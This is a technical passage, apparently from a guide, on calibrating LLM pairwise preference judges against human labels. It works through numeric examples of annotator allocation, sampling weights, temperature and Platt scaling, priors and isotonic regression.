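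If the aim is a reliable majority verdict, harder items should get more annotators. *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024) had 20 or 21 people judge whether passages in news interviews were paraphrases, then used their labels to simulate several rules for recruiting annotators. Rules that added annotators until the votes were clear enough worked better than a fixed number per item. The chosen rule used about 6.8 annotators per item on average, with three for most items and up to 15 for hard ones.

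But such a rule distorts vote shares. If the true share is 0.70 and recruitment stops as soon as either response has three votes, the vote share at stopping averages 0.73, because voting ends sooner when early results are lopsided. A developer reusing these labels to fit a map should take only the first vote on each pair.

### A large test with simulated annotators

*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains the most direct comparison between labeling many pairs and collecting many labels per pair. It defines the population preference for a pair as the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers response B. If every annotator has a fixed opinion, this is the share of the population that prefers B. The definition doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry model, and it makes the average of several annotators' votes an unbiased estimate of the preference.

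Instead of fitting a map, they fine-tuned the judge itself to write out this probability. They spent the same budget of 50,000 annotations in two ways:

- For supervised fine-tuning, they used 5,000 prompts with ten annotations each, and trained the judge to write the average vote.
- For reinforcement learning, they used 50,000 prompts with one annotation each. The judge wrote a probability p and earned a reward of 1 − (p − y)², where y was the single label. A variant used a reward based on log loss.

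Because squared error and log loss are proper, the expected reward is highest when the judge reports the population preference, even though it sees only one vote per prompt. (The log version clips probabilities near 0 and 1.)

Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model, supplied the training annotations in place of people. It labelled each pair while playing a persona drawn at random. The seven personas included a technical specialist, a safety advocate, a "concision champion" and an everyday user, who had four times the weight of the others. The same process produced the main test set of 1,000 prompts, with ten annotations each. In the table, squared error compares the judge's probability with the share of the ten votes, and agreement measures whether the judge matches their majority. Temperature scaling calibrates the judge by dividing every logit by one fitted number.

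| Method | Gemma-2-9B squared error | Gemma ECE | Gemma agreement | Qwen-2.5-7B squared error | Qwen ECE | Qwen agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, uncorrected | 0.116 | 0.129 | 80.7% | 0.178 | 0.210 | 73.8% |
| Token probabilities, temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.083 | 80.7% | 0.117 | 0.153 | 74.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 5,000 × 10 | 0.097 | 0.097 | 83.1% | 0.114 | 0.134 | 82.6% |
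| Reinforcement learning, squared-error reward, 50,000 × 1 | 0.076 | 0.088 | 87.1% | 0.089 | 0.102 | 85.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, log reward, 50,000 × 1 | 0.093 | 0.114 | 85.5% | 0.119 | 0.147 | 82.4% |

Reinforcement learning with the squared-error reward beat supervised fine-tuning on every measure in the table. It also made the judges less sensitive to the order of the responses. Qwen's verdict stayed the same after a swap on 90% of pairs, up from 65% with token probabilities. Li and colleagues conclude that varied prompts are worth more than precise labels. On Gemma, temperature scaling had the lowest ECE and a lower squared error than supervised fine-tuning, which contradicts their claim that fine-tuning consistently beat the calibration baselines on all metrics.

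Li and colleagues computed ECE against the majority of the ten votes, so the ECE columns need careful reading. A judge that gave 0.70 to every pair with a 70/30 split would match the population exactly but still have an ECE of 0.30 on those pairs, because the majority would always favor the response the judge preferred. Squared error against the vote share suits soft labels better. By that measure, fitting a single number achieved about 80% of the best method's improvement on Gemma and about 70% on Qwen.

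The comparison changed both the training method and the allocation of labels. To separate the two, Li and colleagues trained Qwen by reinforcement learning on the 5,000 prompts with ten annotations each. It did better than the untrained judge but worse than when trained on 50,000 prompts with one label each. This supports spreading labels across more prompts, though only for one model. If the smaller run also made a single pass through its data, as the main one did, it had about a tenth as many training updates, which could explain part of the gap.

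The fine-tuned judges were tested against human labels on two datasets. On PandaLM, a set of 1,000 comparisons labelled by three experts each, the Gemma judge trained with the squared-error reward matched the majority 73.2% of the time, against 66.5% for GPT-4. No PandaLM results are reported for Gemma before fine-tuning, so we don't know how much the training helped. On 900 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbot responses, people preferred Gemma 1.0 to Gemma 1.1 in 43% of comparisons. The fine-tuned judges came closest to that rate, and the best was off by 7 percentage points. Neither test shows whether people really split 80/20 on pairs where a judge gives a probability of 0.8. The simulated annotators may also disagree on different pairs than real annotators do, since one model wrote all their votes.

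### Drawing the pairs

The sample should come from the pairs that the judge will label for training, after filtering, so that it has the same kinds of prompts and responses from the same models. A public preference dataset is a poor substitute because its pairs may be harder or easier, and a difference in difficulty shifted the probes' calibration on RewardBench. Taking one pair per prompt is also better, because pairs from the same prompt tend to share its difficulties and add less information.

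Simple random sampling gives every pair the same chance of selection and needs no weights. Its drawback is that overconfident judges put most pairs near the top of the scale, so few labels fall elsewhere. Stratified sampling divides the pairs into groups, or strata, and draws a chosen number from each. Consider an invented pool of 100,000 pairs and a budget of 300 labels:

| Judge's confidence | Pairs in pool | People agree | Labels, random | Standard error, random | Labels, stratified | Standard error, stratified | Weight |
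|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.7 | 10,000 | 55% | about 30 | 0.091 | 100 | 0.050 | 100 |
| 0.7–0.9 | 20,000 | 65% | about 60 | 0.062 | 100 | 0.048 | 200 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 70,000 | 80% | about 210 | 0.028 | 100 | 0.040 | 700 |

The weight is the inverse of a pair's probability of selection. In the top group that probability is 100 out of 70,000, so each labelled pair stands for 700 pairs in the pool. Without weights, the average agreement in the stratified sample would be 67%. With them, it is 74.5%, the correct figure for the pool. The same weights apply to any overall measure:

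weighted log loss = Σ wᵢ × lossᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Sampling equally from each group nearly halves the standard error in the lowest group, but raises the standard error of overall agreement from 0.025 to 0.030. That is a poor trade if most training pairs are in the top group. One compromise is to sample in proportion to group size but set a minimum for each group, such as 50 labels. The developer should record each pair's probability of selection when drawing the sample, because it may be impossible to reconstruct later.

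Fitting the map itself doesn't require weights if the strata depend only on the judge's raw probability and the map can take the right shape, because oversampling one region doesn't change the agreement rate at any given probability. Weights matter when the map is too simple to fit every region, because they make it fit best where most of the pairs are. They also matter when the strata depend on something that isn't an input to the map, such as the topic of the prompt. Weights can't correct for pairs that had no chance of selection, so labels collected only on doubtful pairs give a biased map.

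The sample also has to cover a range of raw probabilities. *DIAL* (2026), which calibrates pairwise judges with limited human labels, sets a formal condition that the human comparisons must meet for the data to determine the calibration parameters. For a map with a slope and an intercept, labels at a single raw probability would fix one point on the line but leave its slope unknown.

### Keeping a test part

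Labels set aside for testing leave fewer for fitting, so *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) treats human labels as a limited supply that calibration and validation have to share. With only a few hundred labels, both the fitted temperature and the test of it are uncertain. At an agreement rate of 75%, the 95% margin of error is about 8.5 percentage points with 100 test labels and about 5 with 300. A calibration map with one or two parameters can't capture much detail, so with 1,000 labels it makes sense to fit on 300 to 500 and test on the rest.

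With 300 labels or fewer, cross-validation uses them more efficiently than a single held-out split. The developer divides the sample into five parts, fits the map on four and scores it on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been used for scoring. The final map is fitted on all the labels, and the five scores estimate how well it will do. Any split should keep all pairs from one prompt together, including both orders of each pair. The two orders count as one label because they come from a single human choice.

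The test must use the same target as the fit. If the developer fits the map to individual choices and then tests it against the majority votes of five raters, a correct label of 0.70 will look 14 points too low. When test pairs have several labels each, scoring against each rater separately, as Resnick and colleagues recommend, gives an unbiased estimate of performance against a random rater.

### Giving people and the judge the same question

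*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgments made under particular instructions, cultural contexts and time pressure. An annotator may choose a longer response because it looks more helpful, or reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. The wording of the instructions can encourage or discourage these habits. For example, Li and colleagues instructed their "concision champion" persona to penalise unnecessary words and another persona to value depth and nuance.

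If the judge's prompt asks which summary is more accurate and the annotators' instructions ask which they like better, the judge and the annotators will disagree more often, so the calibration map will lower the judge's confidence. The resulting probabilities may be calibrated to the annotators' preferences, but they will rank the pairs poorly because the judge was assessing accuracy. The developer should settle the human instructions first, since they define the preference that the reward model will learn, and then write the judge's prompt to match. The annotators and the judge should be given the same criteria, conversation history and full responses.

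Annotators should also have the same answer options as the judge, so if the judge has to choose a response, they should too. If they can report ties, counting a tie as half a win for each response keeps the pair in the sample. Dropping ties removes the closest pairs and makes people look more decisive than they are. Annotators should see the two responses in random order and without the judge's verdict, which could sway them. A pilot of 20 or 30 pairs can expose unclear instructions before the developer spends the main budget.

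## Fitting one or two parameters: temperature and Platt scaling

Each pair in the human sample now has a raw probability from the judge and a choice from a person. The simplest calibration maps rescale the judge's logits to make those choices as probable as possible. These maps have one to three fitted parameters, so a few hundred labels can be enough.

### Three formulas

Let p be the raw probability that response A wins, and let z be its logit, log(p / (1 − p)).

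| Map | Corrected probability for A | Fitted numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | σ(z / T) | T |
| Platt scaling | σ(a z + c) | a, c |
| Beta calibration | σ(a log p − b log(1 − p) + c) | a, b, c |

Platt (1999) converted the scores of support vector machines into probabilities by passing them through a sigmoid with a fitted slope and intercept. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) proposed temperature scaling, a one-parameter version, in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They knew of no earlier use of it for calibration, but Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace it to a test that the statistician Cox published in 1958. Cox estimated the slope 1/T and took a value below 1 to mean that the forecasts vary too much. In *Beta calibration*, Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017) added a third parameter so that the map can correct high and low probabilities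 by different amounts.

Temperature scaling raises the judge's odds to the power 1/T. With T = 2, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1. Values of T above 1 pull every probability towards 0.5, and values below 1 push it away. The formula needs only the odds, so it works for stated confidences as well as token probabilities, but the developer has to clip a stated confidence of 100% before applying the formula.

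An example from Kull and colleagues shows how a judge could need temperature scaling. Suppose a classifier receives several copies of one perfectly calibrated piece of evidence and treats them as independent. With two copies, it doubles the logit, so the right correction is to divide the logit by two. A judge that counted a summary's length, detail and completeness as three separate points in its favour would be overconfident for much the same reason.

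Platt scaling on a judge should take the logit as its input, not the probability. Kull and colleagues note that a sigmoid fitted directly to probabilities cannot return them unchanged, so it can miscalibrate a judge that was already calibrated. A sigmoid fitted to logits leaves the probabilities unchanged when a = 1 and c = 0.

The extra parameters often add little. Guo and colleagues tested a classifier that labels film reviews positive or negative, a two-way choice like a preference pair, using 872 reviews for validation. Temperature scaling cut the classifier's ECE from 6.6% to 1.8%, and two versions of Platt scaling with more parameters also reached 1.8%.

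### Fitting a temperature to 200 labels

Suppose people have labelled 200 pairs. The judge's confidence was 0.90 on 100 of them, and people agreed with 75 of those verdicts. Its confidence was 0.99 on the other 100, and people agreed with 88. The logits of the two confidences are log 9 = 2.197 and log 99 = 4.595.

The best temperature is the one with the lowest log loss on these labels. Trying a few values shows where it lies:

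| T | 0.90 becomes | 0.99 becomes | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (uncorrected) | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.608 |
| 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.494 |
| 2.0 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.467 |
| 2.2 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.465 |
| 2.5 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.468 |
| 3.0 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.478 |

Mattei and Loureiro prove that log loss is a convex function of 1/T, so the search can't get stuck in a false minimum, and any standard optimiser will do. At the minimum the derivative is zero, which gives the condition

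2.197 × (75 − 100 σ(2.197 / T)) + 4.595 × (88 − 100 σ(4.595 / T)) = 0.

The solution is T = 2.20. At this temperature, the map predicts 73.0 agreements in the first group, about two too few, and 88.9 in the second, about one too many. The fit weights each error by its group's logit, which is about twice as large in the second group, so the two errors cancel. A map that matched both groups exactly would lower the average log loss only from 0.4653 to 0.4646.

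As a check, the developer can choose T so that average confidence equals overall agreement, which is 81.5% in the example. This gives T = 2.15. Mattei and Loureiro describe this method as a competitive alternative to minimising log loss.

The curvature of the log loss shows how precisely the labels fix the temperature. If q is the corrected probability, each pair contributes z² q(1 − q) to the second derivative of the total loss with respect to 1/T:

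- The 100 pairs at 0.90 contribute 100 × 2.197² × 0.730 × 0.270 = 95.
- The 100 pairs at 0.99 contribute 100 × 4.595² × 0.889 × 0.111 = 208.

The total is 303, so the standard error of 1/T is 1/√303, or 0.057. The estimate of 1/T is 0.454, so its 95% interval is 0.454 ± 0.113, or 0.341 to 0.566. Taking reciprocals gives a 95% interval for T of 1.8 to 2.9.

A raw probability of 0.99 becomes σ(4.595 × 0.454) = 0.89. Putting the two ends of the interval into the same formula gives 0.83 and 0.93. A raw 0.90 becomes 0.73, with an interval of 0.68 to 0.78.

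These 200 labels leave no doubt that the judge is overconfident, since T = 1 is more than nine standard errors away. They are less informative about the exact reward margin. The raw 0.99 would have trained the reward model towards a margin of 4.60. The corrected target is 2.08, but anything from 1.57 to 2.60 is consistent with the labels. If the mix of pairs and the agreement rates stay the same, other sample sizes would give these intervals:

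| Labels | 95% interval for T | 0.99 becomes | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.5 to 4.4 | 0.74 to 0.96 | 1.05 to 3.12 |
| 200 | 1.8 to 2.9 | 0.83 to 0.93 | 1.57 to 2.60 |
| 800 | 2.0 to 2.5 | 0.86 to 0.91 | 1.83 to 2.34 |

Quadrupling the number of labels halves the standard error. Fifty labels are enough to show that this judge needs correcting, and most of the benefit comes from replacing 0.99 with about 0.89. The intervals assume that a single temperature fits the judge and that labels are independent, so they are too narrow if a few annotators supplied most of the labels.

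### Why swapping the responses removes the intercept

The names A and B are arbitrary once the developer has averaged the judge's probabilities over both orders. If A has a raw probability of p, then B has 1 − p, and the corrected probabilities must also add up to 1. A calibration map f therefore has to satisfy

f(1 − p) = 1 − f(p).

Swapping the responses changes the sign of the logit, because log((1 − p) / p) = −z, so Platt scaling gives B a probability of σ(−a z + c). For A's and B's probabilities to add up to 1, B's must equal 1 − σ(a z + c), which is σ(−a z − c). The two expressions for B match only if the intercept c is zero. This leaves σ(a z), which is temperature scaling with T = 1/a.

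For beta calibration, the condition is that the corrected logit changes sign when p and 1 − p trade places:

a log(1 − p) − b log p + c = −(a log p − b log(1 − p) + c).

Moving everything to one side leaves (a − b) × log(p(1 − p)) + 2c = 0. This has to hold for every p, and log(p(1 − p)) varies with p, so a must equal b and c must be zero. Beta calibration therefore also reduces to temperature scaling. Its extra parameters suit tasks where the two classes differ in kind, such as spam and ordinary mail, but in a preference pair they can only fit noise or a flaw in the data.

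Position bias is one such flaw. Suppose the developer ran the judge only with A listed first, and the judge adds 1.27 to the logit of the first response, as in the earlier example of the two summaries. The correction is then (z − 1.27) / T, and with T = 2.2, Platt scaling will fit an intercept of −1.27 / 2.2, or −0.58. This corrects a constant position bias, but running both orders removes it without human labels. If the annotators saw the pairs in the same order as the judge, any bias they had towards the first response would also affect the intercept.

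A nonzero intercept can also come from the way the developer codes the labels. In the 200-label example, the input was the judge's confidence and the label was whether people agreed, so "A" was always the response the judge favoured. Platt scaling on that data matches both groups exactly, with a slope of 0.37 and an intercept of 0.28. At a raw probability of 0.5, the fitted map gives the favoured response 0.57. But the judge favours neither response at that point, so the map would give both of them 0.57, although the two probabilities should sum to 1. The intercept's standard error is 0.52, so the data aren't good evidence that it differs from zero.

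Public datasets often store each pair as a chosen and a rejected response. If A is always the chosen response, every label is 1, and a larger intercept always improves the Platt scaling fit. Temperature scaling isn't affected by this ordering, because swapping a pair's responses along with its label doesn't change the pair's log loss.

A developer can use the intercept, c, to test the data. After averaging over both orders and assigning the names A and B at random, the developer fits Platt scaling once and checks c. With the 200 labels above, the standard error of c would be about 0.18, so a value beyond ±0.36 is a reason to check the prompt and the code. The final map should then be a temperature. If the software can't fit a slope without an intercept, entering every pair twice, once in each direction, forces the intercept to zero, but the reported standard errors will be too small by a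 factor of √2.

Li lets the corrected logit include extra terms for features of an item, such as its topic. By the same argument, any term added for a preference pair has to change sign when the responses swap. The difference in length between A and B changes sign, so a term for it could correct a judge that overrates long answers. The topic of the prompt stays the same, so it can only affect the temperature.

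### Temperatures for real systems

Published temperatures for judges that compare two responses are hard to find. The closest figures come from related tasks, or from a rough calculation using results described earlier:

| System | What its probabilities predict | Temperature | 0.99 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot trained with human feedback, 2022 | Correct answers | 2.5 | 0.86 |
| BERT-as-a-Judge, 2026 | Correct answers | 1.75 | 0.93 |
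| GPT-4-turbo, from Jung and colleagues' figures | Majority preference between summaries | about 2.8 | 0.84 |
| Landesberg's judge, from the two end bins | Winner by reference scores | 4 to 9 | 0.63 to 0.74 |

The first figure comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), which mainly studied base models and found that they were often well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. In what it calls a quick experiment, the paper also tested a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), whose calibration looked very poor. Dividing that model's logits by the same temperature, 2.5, largely fixed the problem on three separate evaluations. The paper warns that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort probabilities in ways that a temperature can't correct. Developers now use reinforcement learning much more heavily, which is a reason not to copy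 the value.

In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on about a million labels from a larger language model to decide whether an answer matches a reference answer. The small model's probabilities were already reasonable, and a temperature of 1.75 made them almost perfectly calibrated. A general-purpose preference judge would probably need a higher temperature, because this model's task has a right answer and the model was trained directly on that task.

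The GPT-4-turbo temperature is estimated as if every pair had the average confidence. Dividing the logit of that average (about 0.96, logit 3.18) by the logit of the agreement rate (76%, logit 1.15) gives 2.8. The last row uses the same calculation for each end bin. Its wide range means that one temperature would fit that judge poorly, or that the bins mix very different raw probabilities.

### When labels number in the tens

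With very few labels, the best-fitting temperature can be badly wrong. Suppose the developer has 20 labels, ten at each confidence level, and people happen to agree with the judge on eight of the first ten and all of the second, two more agreements than expected from the earlier rates. The fitted temperature is then 1.25, and 0.99 becomes 0.975 instead of 0.89. If people had agreed with all 20 verdicts, the log loss would keep falling as T approached zero, and the map would turn every confidence into certainty.

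For the case where every label agrees, Mattei and Loureiro suggest either requiring T to be at least 1, so that the map never raises the judge's confidence, or smoothing the labels slightly. The first remedy would not help with the 18 agreements out of 20, because T is already 1.25 there.

A prior on the temperature deals with both cases. It is a statement, made before seeing the labels, of which temperatures are plausible. Since T multiplies and divides, a normal distribution on log T treats doubling and halving it as equally large changes. The table above suggests a centre of 2.5. A standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale then puts 95% of the prior between 0.9 and 6.7. To combine it with the labels, the developer minimises

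total log loss + (log T − log 2.5)² / (2 × 0.5²).

The first term must be a sum over all labels, because an average would give the prior the same weight however many labels there were.

With 20 labels, the prior raises the fitted temperature from 1.25 to 1.64, which turns a judge probability of 0.99 into 0.94. If all 20 verdicts had matched the human labels, the fitted temperature would be 1.14 with the prior and zero without it. With all 200 labels, the prior only raises the temperature from 2.20 to 2.22.

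The prior carries about as much information as 13 labels. With 200 labels, the standard error of log T is the standard error of 1/T divided by 1/T, or 0.057 / 0.454 = 0.127, and 200 × (0.127 / 0.5)² is about 13. The estimate of log T is then roughly a weighted average of what the labels and the prior each imply, with a weight of N / (N + 13) on N labels: 0.61 for 20 labels, 0.79 for 50 and 0.94 for 200.

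The fewer the labels, the more the centre of the prior matters. The best guide is the temperatures the developer has fitted for earlier versions of the same judge, which also justify a narrower spread than 0.5. Li instead shrinks the three parameters of beta calibration towards the values that leave the probabilities unchanged. The equivalent for a temperature is T = 1. This is cautious when nothing is known about a system, but most evidence on judges shows overconfidence, and a prior centred on 1 would leave too much of it uncorrected.

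### What one temperature cannot repair

Dividing logits by a temperature keeps the pairs in the same order, as any increasing map does, so AUROC stays the same. It also keeps the judge's verdict on every pair, because dividing a logit by a positive number doesn't change its sign. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) presents this as a safeguard because the correction can't lower accuracy, but it can't raise accuracy either.

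Suppose the agreement counts in the example were reversed, with 88 at a confidence of 0.90 and 75 at 0.99. This might happen if the judge were most confident about long, polished answers that people found tiresome. The best temperature would be 2.8, which would give 0.69 to the pairs where people agree with the judge 88% of the time and 0.84 to those where they agree 75% of the time. Average confidence would look reasonable, but the soft labels would train the reward model to treat the more contested pairs as clearer.

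A temperature also can't supply information that the judge lacked. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, report that temperature scaling was inadequate for process reward models, which score the steps of a solution while a language model is still writing it. The chance that the solution ends up correct depends partly on which language model is writing, and the reward model's input doesn't include that. They retrained the reward model's final layer instead. A preference judge has a similar problem if different groups of annotators have different preferences and the prompt doesn't identify the group.

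Some judges need more correction on certain inputs than on others. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that the loss of calibration after RLHF varied, so they trained a model to predict a separate temperature for each token. They fitted it on a standard fine-tuning dataset, which supplies far more training signal than a few hundred human choices. A small human sample is usually enough to fit, at most, a separate temperature for each of a few broad kinds of prompt.

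Extreme probabilities are a more common problem for preference labels. Under temperature scaling, the corrected probability always approaches 1 as the raw probability does. Human agreement may level off well before that, because people's tastes differ even on pairs where the judge's probability is close to 1. With T = 2.2, a raw probability of 0.9999 becomes 0.985, but the 200-label sample doesn't show how people choose on such pairs. If their agreement levelled off at 90%, the correct margin would be 2.20, but temperature scaling would give 4.18. A simple precaution is to cap raw probabilities at the highest level that the human sample covers well. In the example, a cap of 0.99 would bring every raw probability above it to 0.89 after scaling.

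## Fitting a step function: isotonic regression, and choosing a method

Temperature scaling fits well only if a single number can correct the judge at every level of confidence. Isotonic regression makes a weaker assumption: people agree with the judge at least as often when its confidence is higher. Let c be the judge's confidence on a pair, and let y be 1 if people agreed with its verdict and 0 if they didn't. Among all non-decreasing functions g, isotonic regression picks the one that minimises

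Σ (yᵢ − g(cᵢ))².

The solution is a step function, and it also has the lowest log loss of any non-decreasing function on those labels. Zadrozny and Elkan applied the method to classifier probabilities in 2002.

### Pooling eight pairs

The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds the steps by sorting the pairs by confidence and working upwards. Whenever a value is lower than the one before it, the algorithm merges the two and averages them. Suppose the judge's confidences are 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.72, 0.80, 0.88, 0.93 and 0.98, and the labels are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1.

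1. The first two labels, 0 and 1, are in order. The label at 0.65 is 0, which is lower than the 1 at 0.60, so those two pairs merge into a block with a value of 0.5. That is above the 0 at 0.55, so the merging stops.
2. The labels at 0.72 and 0.80 are both 1, but the label at 0.88 is 0. Merging 0.80 and 0.88 gives 0.5, which is still lower than the 1 at 0.72. The block therefore takes in that pair too, and its value becomes 2/3.
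3. The labels at 0.93 and 0.98 are both 1, so nothing more needs merging.

The fitted values are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.67, 0.67, 0.67, 1 and 1. If several pairs have the same confidence, the algorithm first averages their labels.

### What the steps do to soft labels

Fitting a soft label of 1 exactly requires an infinite reward margin, and here that label rests on two human choices. Collecting more labels doesn't solve this. If all the confidences differ, the map ends at exactly 1 whenever people agreed with the judge on the most confident pair. If the agreement rate near the top is 88%, that happens 88% of the time, whether the sample has 80 labels or 8,000. The step at 1 covers the consecutive agreements starting from the most confident pair, which average 0.88 / 0.12, or about 7 pairs. In a sample of 300, that is 2.4% of the pairs, so about 2,400 pairs in a pool of 100,000 would get a label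 of 1.

At the other end, the fitted value of 0 reverses the judge's verdict. A single human disagreement would train the reward model to treat the other response as the certain winner on every pair where the judge's confidence is 0.55. Any fitted value below 0.5 also reverses the verdict, but with less certainty.

The flat steps also erase differences between confidences, so 0.72 and 0.88 both become 0.67. On the eight pairs used for fitting, AUROC rises from 0.73 to 0.83 because pooling turns wrongly ordered confidences into ties, which count half. AUROC can never fall on the fitting data. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) gives the method's other name, the ROC convex hull method, which refers to this property. On new pairs, however, the ties may lower AUROC.

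### Repairing the fit

The first repair restores swap symmetry, which, as in the previous section, requires the labels for A and B to add up to 1. Fitting on confidence achieves most of this, because the favoured response gets g(c) and the other gets 1 − g(c). But if g falls below 0.5, raising the judge's probability for A from 0.45 to 0.55 can lower A's label. The developer should therefore raise every fitted value below 0.5 to 0.5. This gives the same map that the algorithm would produce from raw probabilities if every pair were entered in both directions. If a value well below 0.5 rests on many labels, the developer should investigate before raising it, because the prompt or the code may have a fault. For example, if people agreed with only 15 of 50 verdicts, the rate would be almost three standard errors below one half.

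The top of the map also needs a cap. Li's cap of 0.999 keeps the log loss finite but still allows a margin of 6.9. A better cap depends on the number of labels in the top step. If all n labels are agreements, a disagreement rate of up to about 3/n is still plausible at the 95% level. The cap would then be 0.90 for thirty unanimous labels and 0.95 for sixty.

Pseudo-counts, which are invented labels added to the sample, give a less abrupt limit. The developer can add one agreement at a confidence of 0.50 and one disagreement at 1.00 before running the algorithm:

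| Confidence | People agreed | Isotonic fit | With two added labels | Then interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | no | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.65 | no | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 0.72 | yes | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 0.80 | yes | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 0.88 | no | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.93 | yes | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.98 | yes | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The added labels matter less as the sample grows. A top step with 100 unanimous labels, for example, would get 0.99. The developer has to add these labels before pooling. If the developer instead adds one agreement and one disagreement to each finished step, a step with 90 agreements out of 100 becomes 0.89 and a higher step with two out of two becomes 0.75, so the values no longer rise from step to step.

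The last column of the table joins the centres of the steps with straight lines, so pairs that fall between two centres get different labels again. *MLPlatt* (2026), which calibrates ranking models, uses a similar version of isotonic regression as a baseline. The baseline sorts the data into bins, fits the steps to the bins and interpolates between them. Binning first also prevents steps that rest on one or two labels. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) requires at least ten items in each bin of its histogram method and warns that isotonic regression has no such safeguard. Ten is still a low minimum, because at an agreement rate of 80% the standard error of a ten-label bin is 0.13.

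Bootstrap averaging also smooths the steps. The developer draws a few hundred samples of the same size from the labelled pairs, with replacement, fits a map to each and averages the maps. The steps fall in different places each time, so the average rises more gradually, and it still never decreases. Averaging doesn't fix the extreme values at the ends, though. In the example, 90% of the resamples include at least one of the top two pairs, and the map fitted to each of those takes 0.98 to 1. The average at 0.98 is therefore at least 0.90 unless each resample also includes the added labels.

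### How many labels the steps need

*Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) summarizes the usual view that Platt scaling needs fewer labels if its sigmoid shape is right but is biased otherwise, while isotonic regression tends to overfit small samples. In theory, where agreement rises smoothly with confidence, the error of an isotonic fit at a given point shrinks with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving the error takes eight times as many labels. Halving the error of a fitted temperature takes four times as many, provided the assumed shape is right.

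A rough calculation shows when the extra flexibility pays. Fitting k parameters to N labels raises the expected log loss on new pairs by about k/(2N), and each step of an isotonic fit counts as roughly one parameter. Let D be the log loss per pair that the best temperature would still waste with unlimited labels, because its shape is wrong. An isotonic fit with k steps, repaired at the ends, then beats temperature scaling when

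N > (k − 1) / (2D).

Consider an invented judge whose agreement with people levels off, with a third of the pairs at each confidence:

| Confidence | People agree | Best temperature (3.6) | Temperature with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 55% | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 80% | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 0.999 | 82% | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Wasted log loss per pair | | 0.022 | 0.002 |

Temperature scaling does badly here, and ten isotonic steps would overtake it at about 200 labels. But the developer can also add a single parameter, e, that limits how high the corrected probability can go:

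P(A wins) = (1 − 2e) σ(z / T) + e.

As before, z is the judge's logit for A. The formula satisfies swap symmetry, and its output never exceeds 1 − e. The last column uses T = 0.64 and e = 0.18. Isotonic regression would need about 2,500 labels to beat this map. It would need more than 6,000 to beat the temperature fitted to the 200 labels in the previous section, if the misfit there is as small as the 0.0007 estimated from those labels.

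### Comparisons on judges and other models

The largest recent comparison, *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026), tested 17 calibration methods with four judges, including GPT-5 and Kimi K3, on five datasets in which people and judges rate responses from 1 to 5. Isotonic regression cut the median error by 26%, to 0.57 points, and equalled the best method's median rate of exact matches with human scores, but it ranked 12th overall. One weakness was the spread of its scores, which matched the human spread 8.6% less closely than the raw judge's did.

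That weakness doesn't matter for soft labels, which should be averages. An isotonic fit predicts the average human response at each level of the judge's score, and averages vary less than individual responses. People's choices on individual pairs are all 0s and 1s, so a map that reproduced their spread would turn soft labels back into hard ones. The top-ranked method would do this on preference pairs because it matches the quantiles of the judge's scores to those of the human scores.

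Subasic and colleagues also found that methods that learn from labels as they arrive typically had about the same error after 200 labels as after every available label. The dataset mattered more than the method. No method calibrated the judges well on BiGGen Bench, where each item has its own scoring instructions.

A clinical study shows isotonic regression working with a sample of realistic size, though again on ratings rather than pairs. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard et al., 2026) used a jury of three language models to score diagnoses of patients at a hospital in Johannesburg. Panels of two specialists had scored 330 of the diagnoses on the same 1–5 scales, and the jury was about one point stricter. The researchers fitted a separate isotonic map for each juror and each of four qualities, such as accuracy and patient safety, and tested the maps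 with five-fold cross-validation. Each juror gave whole-number scores, so a map had at most five steps, averaging at least 66 labels each. If a judge's confidence could take any value, the same sample would provide far fewer labels for each value.

Calibration removed the one-point offset, but it also reduced the gap between the best and worst average scores from 29% to 13%. Bassett and colleagues attribute this to the maps raising the jury's scores while the maximum stayed at 5. Averaging probably contributed too, because the jury's scores had rank correlations of only 0.52 to 0.68 with the specialists' scores. On preference pairs, the same effect would move the soft labels towards 0.5, which is correct if the judge only moderately predicts what people prefer.

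Isotonic regression does better in some tests outside language models. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (Roy, 2026) compared methods on five classifiers that predict which telephone customers will leave, using data on 7,043 customers. Isotonic regression was best for four of the five. Temperature scaling failed where the classifiers' probabilities clustered at two separate values, and Platt scaling made classifiers that were already well calibrated slightly worse. Judges' probabilities also form two clusters, near 0 and 1, but the result may not carry over to them. The classifiers were trained with extra weight on the rarer outcome, which shifts all their probabilities in one direction. Temperature scaling can't correct that kind of shift, but a judge shouldn't have one if its probabilities are averaged over both orders of the responses.

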